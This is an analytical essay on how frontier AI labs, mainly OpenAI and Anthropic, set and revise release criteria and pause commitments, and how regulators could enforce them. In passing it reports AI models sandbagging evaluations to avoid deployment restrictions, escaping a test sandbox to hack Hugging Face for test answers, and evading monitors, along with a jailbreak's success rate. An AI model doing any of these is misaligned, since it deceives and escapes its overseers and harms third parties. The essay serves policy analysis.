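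The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its published framework. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

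The framework's wording favours the Midas Project. In the table of capabilities, the required safeguards column lists protection against misalignment with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the next column, which explains the danger. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't work alone for long is less able to sabotage the company from inside. But as the Midas Project argued, OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the launch. Instead, it explained what it had meant in a note in the system card, which it published with the model.

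Whether OpenAI complied probably depends on which reading is used. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI therefore almost certainly fell short on the Midas Project's reading. On OpenAI's own reading, compliance depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

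OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the model's hacking and autonomy. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated any. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify what it meant in a later version of the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as future work.

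### A footnote before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. For the most capable models of the time, those measures included the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote that lists the attackers its ASL-3 security standard doesn't have to stop. The only insiders previously listed were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version listed all sophisticated insiders and everyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

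Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it publicly. One practical argument for it is that some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and a skilled employee who decides to steal them is very hard to stop. If no lab could meet the standard, it would block every launch or, more likely, people would learn to ignore it.

Anthropic narrowed a release criterion by changing a footnote about a week before it launched Opus 4, the first release that depended on that criterion. If its defences already met the broader standard, it had little reason to make the change then, although staff may have noticed unclear wording as they prepared for the launch. The change is decent evidence that Anthropic softened the criterion, but weak evidence that Opus 4 would have failed the old one. It affected only the standard for preventing theft, and the separate standard for preventing misuse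 stayed the same.

### Google's late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, by which time anyone with a free account could use the model. Google said that the first version was an experimental release and that it had already tested the model for safety.

A late card leaves outsiders unable to check what testing took place, though the testing may still have been done on time. The "experimental" label worked much like Microsoft's exemption for beta versions. Such a label makes sense for a trial with a few hundred volunteers, but much less for a product open to the general public, who face the same risks whatever the company calls it.

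Punctual cards have a limit too. If a lab publishes its card on launch day, outsiders can criticise the decision but can't influence it.

### When labs held back

Labs have also made decisions that delayed releases or reduced sales. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model.

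Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model in a very competitive market. The restriction may also have brought it publicity and grateful corporate customers, so the net cost is hard to estimate. The company's leaders made this choice openly. It shows they were willing to wait, but not whether a reviewer could have forced them to.

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is another counter-example. The model passed all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which obliged it to add monitoring and restrict some customers.

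The largest delay came with GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached that level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over the preceding weeks. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work.

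OpenAI made real sacrifices, but it was also writing the criteria while the launch waited. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising the update. On 1 September it declared the safeguards sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was under way, and it released Astra two days later. The final safeguards may well be strong, but they would be easier to trust if OpenAI had set the standard before it had a finished model to sell.

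### Where the comparison with software fails

A software flaw is usually in a particular piece of code, and once reviewers find it, engineers can reproduce it and check the fix. Model evaluators instead look for abilities, which may appear only with the right tools, instructions or number of attempts. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do.

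The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily a short test can miss a weakness in a model's safeguards. In about 10 hours, the institute developed a jailbreak that got past the safeguards on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. If all the requests were equally difficult, each attempt had about a 0.75 percent chance of success, and a tester who stopped after 10 attempts would have had a 93 percent chance of seeing them all fail.

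Unlike a database undergoing a penetration test, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the lab can't patch those copies or take them back. The lab therefore can't release first and fix mistakes later, which justifies a much stricter review. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it retrained a version to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside reviewers' comments led to changes in that experiment.

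Most of the leading American models run only on servers that the lab or its partners control. The lab can correct or withdraw these models as easily as any other online service, provided nobody steals the weights. But it can't take back a weapon design or an attack program that the model has already given someone.

### Harm before launch

AI models can cause harm before they are released, but launch reviews are based on the assumption that a product becomes dangerous when customers get it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says the models were apparently trying to get the answers to the test.

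Accounts of the discovery differ. OpenAI says its own security team noticed the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems when the two companies made contact. In a joint letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 state attorneys general say OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI. The letter relies on press reports, and neither source is neutral, since the attorneys general are threatening legal action and OpenAI is defending its reputation.

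The attorneys general also cite reports of earlier warnings, including tests in which someone had disconnected the monitoring systems. OpenAI had itself published a milder warning. In two of its hacking exercises in early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex reached its goal through unintended weaknesses in the test setup. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and discussed the episodes mainly as evidence of the model's skill, though they were also evidence that a capable model might attack the test itself.

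A stricter launch review would not have prevented the incident. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would not have reached that review. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Pausing them would have removed the immediate danger, but labs need some way to measure hacking ability to decide which safeguards a model requires.

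OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also added an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

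The new monitoring has an unusually strict rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. People who want to continue must then show that doing so is safe, the reverse of NASA's approach before the Challenger launch. But the rule works only if the monitors raise an alert, and Astra sometimes evaded them when OpenAI told it to during certain sabotage tasks.

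## Pause commitments that depend on competitors

A lab that holds back a model to finish its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all responded by making some requirements in their safety frameworks depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's position has changed the most. It first promised to pause, with a narrow exception, and now promises to delay only in narrow circumstances.

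### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out safeguards for each level of model capability. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

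The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then try to persuade the US government to regulate.

The promise was therefore conditional from the start, though many people took it as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression (Karnofsky, *responsible scaling policy v3*, 2026). He had helped the evaluator METR develop the idea of such policies, and he writes that a voluntary pause was never one of the policies' main goals.

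Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state-backed hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it covers three situations:

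| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
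| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor is safe. Yet the pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race with a careless rival.

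The promise to delay while in the lead can also expire before the safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, needs nine months to finish its safeguards, and considers a two-month lead insignificant. If it pauses while its rivals continue, its lead shrinks to two months after four months. It may then launch with five months of safety work unfinished.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible main cause. In July Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't qualify if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A model that could help someone make a known biological weapon doesn't trigger the promises to delay unless it also meets this standard.

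Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it may still pause whenever it chooses. It also added a requirement that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both approve the Risk Report if it decides to launch largely because other companies' models are already dangerous. This is the closest the trust comes to a veto. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so probably decides whether the danger from other companies' models was a big enough reason for launching to require the trust's approval.

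### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must also announce the reduction, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

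Google DeepMind's clause is looser than OpenAI's and has no comparable list of conditions. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause starts from a high standard and lets the company lower it, whereas Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals are safe or far behind. The starting point matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because OpenAI's safeguards should then stay in place, while Anthropic's rule requires no delay. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation applies.

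OpenAI's conditions have weaknesses too. A company can easily have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. And once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may seem to add little risk, so a company can nearly always make that case for its own.

### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for dropping the pause has three premises:

1. If one lab pauses, its rivals carry on.
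2. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
3. The lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry.

An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admitted in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was making a prediction.

The first premise is plausible for a lab in the middle of the field but less so for the leader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). If so, a leader that pauses should slow its rivals at least a little, because they have less to copy and less to catch up with.

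Recent pauses provide only weak evidence on this point. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September Amodei called for an industry slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a coordinated pause with staff (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Anthropic announced its own delay in November. OpenAI's pause may have encouraged the others, but so may the break-in and the resignations and public warnings that summer. None of these reports shows a rival changing its schedule because OpenAI had paused.

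A pause can reduce the danger even if rivals carry on. Suppose two careful labs each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe every month, and a careless lab adds 0.4. If one of the careful labs pauses and nothing else changes, the monthly total falls from 0.6 points to 0.5. The pause makes things worse only if it adds more than 0.1 points elsewhere, for example because customers and money move to the careless lab, or because the world loses valuable safety research.

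The third premise depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. The company still became one of the industry's leaders. In November 2026 it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to make the weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment, and its shares rose about 7 percent (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The rise may have had other causes, and investors may have found six weeks too short to matter, but these cases show that a short pause doesn't have to ruin a lab.

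Karnofsky was worried about much longer pauses. He argues that the old policy would soon have required protection against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic could have achieved this in time only by pausing, "potentially for years", or by severely restricting its models. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND considers the strongest level of protection "currently not possible". A lab that stopped for years would probably lose most of its influence.

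A pause might still help by alerting the public, but Karnofsky doubts that this would usually work. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping to make biological weapons. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause might someday be the best option, but doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

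This is his best argument, but it also weakens the new policy. If evidence about a lab's own models is this hard to interpret, evidence about its competitors' models will usually be worse, so Anthropic will rarely have the "clear" or "strong" evidence that its promises to delay require.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

GovAI was at first rather negative about the change and later became more positive. It reasons that Anthropic had three options:

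- Keep the promise, pause when necessary, and fall behind.
- Keep the promise, but use the exception to avoid pausing, which would give Anthropic a reason to understate the danger.
- Drop the promise and explain why.

GovAI prefers the last of these. It also points out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so severe.

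GovAI still thinks the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. If Anthropic admits high risk in a Risk Report and justifies launching anyway, that won't have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI fears that some will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

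GovAI had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause under the old promise. The November delay shows that the company will sometimes wait without being forced to. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay was not a response to a particular incident. Ortutay and Nolan describe delayed training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company's leaders made the decision, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

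Just before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, as Nolan reports. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. According to GovAI, Anthropic had already lost some trust by dropping its commitment to pause, because it had let people believe that the commitment was binding.

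Speeding up the race isn't enough to condemn Anthropic, since a careful competitor might make the race less dangerous overall. But any lab can make this argument about itself, and if every lab considers itself more careful than its competitors, none of them will stop.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's presence starts a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice afterward. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. He considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he now wants the industry to slow down.

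Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. As in its policy, the company proposes a much stricter standard for everyone than it adopts alone. Anthropic has also promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

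### How two careful labs can both launch early

Promises that depend on competitors can fail even when the labs involved would all prefer to wait. Suppose labs A and B each have a model that needs two more months of safety work. The table shows the value of each outcome to lab A, and lab B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 10 | 2 |
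| Lab A launches early | 8 | 4 |

Both labs do best if both wait, but lab A will wait only if it thinks lab B is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If lab A hears that lab B is about to launch and lowers its estimate to 40 percent, its expected payoff is 5.2 from waiting and 5.6 from launching early. If lab B hears a similar rumour about lab A, both launch early, and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had waited. Even if both rumours were false at first, each lab can now cite the other's launch as proof that it was right.

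Better information could prevent this, since each lab would wait if it could see that the other was waiting. But if launching alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each lab would do better by launching early whatever the other did. A penalty of 3 for launching early would make waiting the better choice again, but someone would have to impose it.

A central disagreement is whether AI developers would wait if their rivals did. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which suggests he expects some developers to race whatever the others do. Labs that propose shared limits are betting that enough of their rivals would rather wait.

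A rule that a lab must stay safer than its rival, like the one in OpenAI's clause, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two labs each have safeguards worth 10 points, and each aims to stay one point ahead of the other. Outsiders can't see all of a lab's safeguards, so each lab underestimates the other's by two points. Each believes the other is at 8 and drops to 9. In the next round each estimates the other at 7 and drops to 8, and after five rounds both are at 5. OpenAI's requirement to announce any reduction could help by giving the rival a chance to correct the mistake.

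### Limits that apply to everyone

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise that limit over time. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold.

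An agreement like this could remove the main reason for conditional promises, since a lab that stopped at the limit would know its rivals had to stop too. But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman name no outside body to check compliance. A limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still delay a launch, so the education researcher Stephen Downes is too harsh when he dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). But if each lab judges its own safeguards, a determined executive could probably find them sufficient.

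The suggested measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains. Labs usually report its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

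Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But if labs can't see one another's progress, they can't tell whether a rival is keeping to the limit.

### Why the measure could be gamed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

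The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
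| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan isn't a neutral judge, because he works for a competitor and the index is Anthropic's. But the gap between GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss, is large enough to make his point convincing.

A lab could also change its loss without changing its finished model's capability. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that the number depends on how a lab organises its training and formats the test. For example, a lab close to the limit might move some useful material from pretraining to a later stage. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so a common limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company, and outsiders can compare how fast two labs' figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

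Finally, a limit on loss would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan warns that this may be more dangerous, so a lab could obey the limit and still increase the risk.

Setting the limit at the right level would be difficult even if nobody cheated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would have given labs more than two years to improve their safeguards at the old rate, but would give them less than four months at the new one.

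Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game, since a lab would have to hide progress on all of them, but labs would also have more to argue about when the measures disagreed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it already is to get every frontier developer to agree on a way to slow down. An agreement that left out one capable lab would bring back the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its promise, because the other labs could again point to a careless rival.

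## Who could stop a launch from outside the company

If labs agree to wait for one another, somebody outside them has to check that they do. That could be a regulator, a court or an auditor with legal powers. The outsider's job would be to hold each company to go/no-go criteria, which are release criteria fixed in advance, with no launch as the stated consequence of missing them. This requires:

- conditions that the company can't rewrite once it has a product waiting
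- evidence that an outsider can check, ideally by repeating the tests
- a minimum review period, so that the company can't hand over its evidence the night before the launch
- an assessor whom the company can't dismiss
- authority to block the launch
- a penalty that outweighs the gain from launching anyway

A regulator's authority to block a launch also makes violations easier to detect, because anyone can see when a product goes on sale without the required approval. If the regulator lacks that authority, it has to discover that a company skipped part of a private review.

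### How large a fine would have to be

A company that cares only about money will wait for the review if

q × F > c × d

Here q is the chance that a regulator detects the violation and successfully enforces the fine, and F is the fine. As in the earlier inequality comparing delay with loss, c is the profit lost per day of delay and d is the number of days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a frontier developer's first violation. *AI wasn't overhyped* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, or about $274 million a day. If each company earned half of that, it would take in $1 million roughly every ten minutes.

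This comparison makes the fine look smaller than it is, because a delay costs a lab only part of its revenue. Existing customers keep paying for the old model, and many new customers will still buy a month later. Suppose each day of delay reduces the lab's profit by 2 percent of its daily revenue, or about $2.7 million. A 30-day delay then costs $82 million, and the fine would have to exceed $164 million to deter a lab with a 50 percent chance of avoiding it. The table shows the longest delay that would be worth accepting to avoid fines of different sizes.

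| Maximum fine | If detection is certain | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (RAISE Act, first violation) | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| $10 million (the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025) | 3.6 days | 1.8 days |
| 3 percent of annual revenue (EU AI Act) | 18 months | 9 months |

The 2 percent is a guess. If it were 20 percent, each delay in the table would be a tenth as long, but the European fine would still cover a 30-day review if detection were likely enough.

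The inequality also overstates the expected fine needed, because the company itself bears some of the damage from a bad launch. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost $60 million, and finishing the review saved the company $30 million in expected losses. An expected fine of just over $30 million would therefore be enough to change the decision.

Legislators could avoid guessing the right total fine by fining a company for each day it sells a product before completing the review. The company gains nothing from launching early if the daily fine exceeds c/q, which is about $5.5 million in this example. But q falls when the criteria are vague, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company can argue that it meant something else by them.

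### Software and medical devices

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act turns something like a bug bar into law. From 11 December 2027, makers of software and connected devices will not be allowed to put products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. Fines for breaking the main requirements go up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order a product off the market.

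Most makers will assess their own products, however, because the act requires an outside assessor only for some riskier ones, such as firewalls. It also requires regular testing, since a maker that never looked for flaws would have no known ones. The word "exploitable" is more open to dispute, because a maker can decide that an attacker couldn't use a known flaw in practice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block the launch of a medical device over its cybersecurity. Since March 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to submit cybersecurity evidence with their applications to the agency, including a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this evidence, and the maker can't sell the device until the agency decides, so submitting weak evidence delays the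 launch.

The FDA mostly reviews the maker's documents and test results instead of attacking the device itself, so it can still miss a flaw. The rule also leaves out devices already on the market unless the maker files a new application for them. Because hospitals keep equipment for many years, much of the unfixed security risk in medicine is in devices the rule doesn't cover.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing also needed a regulator's approval before it could deliver the 737 MAX, and the regulator approved the plane without catching a fatal design mistake. Airbus had announced a more efficient version of its competing aircraft in 2010. Boeing responded the next year by updating the 737, which was faster than designing a new plane. The update included MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019,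 killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator while on Boeing's payroll. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, and that some of these employees had not passed on problems they knew about. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

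Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the plane as nearly unchanged. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. A full description of MCAS would have made that training harder to avoid.

The FAA therefore had the authority to block the plane but lacked the evidence to use that authority well. Delegation doesn't always fail, though. Regulators had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, partly because manufacturers know their aircraft best, and flying became much safer during that time. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them.

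### Checks the US government removed

In 2022 the US government began requiring its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to submit evidence as well, so officials could check the attestations. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025, and in January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general attestation requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. The administration argued that the rules put compliance paperwork ahead of real investment in security.

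The government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies, and the board never published that review. Both the board and the attestation rule rested on executive decisions, so a new administration could remove them without a vote in Congress.

### What AI laws allow before a launch

Three US states now regulate frontier developers directly, but none requires a lab to get approval before it releases a model.

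| Law | Main duties of the lab | Outside check | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | None before launch | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | None before launch | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 | None |
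| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of the largest models | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

California's law makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding, because a lab can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But the lab writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could soften a criterion, launch the next day and explain the change later. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out that ban.

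Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an outside audit. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), its SB 315 was the first in the country to require a third party to audit whether labs follow their own safety commitments. An annual audit is too slow to stop a particular launch. If launches are spread evenly over the year, the average model will have been on sale for six months when the auditor arrives. But the auditor can look for patterns that no single launch reveals, such as exceptions without end dates or executives who overrule reviewers nine times out of ten.

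The EU has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a lab can still launch first and argue afterwards, but it would risk a much larger fine than in New York.

The EU presumes that a model needs the extra scrutiny if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This kind of threshold is convenient because a lab knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. Tech Policy Press, discussing the US government's plans, points out that labs can stay just under the threshold or add dangerous abilities later with training that uses little computing. It recommends using the amount of computing only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and checks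 for important changes after training.

Other officials can act under general laws, usually after the harm has occurred. The 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General issued, they told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any internal complaints about the safeguards on its tests. They would need a court order to stop the tests, but their demand makes it riskier for a company to lose or delete evidence that a later case would need.

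### The gate Washington improvised

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the hacking abilities of frontier models. It directed officials to set up a classified process for deciding which models it covered, and a voluntary framework under which labs could give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

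Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use a week later, along with Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. On 12 June the government used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

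Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Faegre Drinker, it replied that the technique involved minor, known vulnerabilities that other companies' public models could also find. The public can't judge who was right, because the government had published no test that the model failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason, and adds that bad relations with Anthropic made the government's motives hard to determine.

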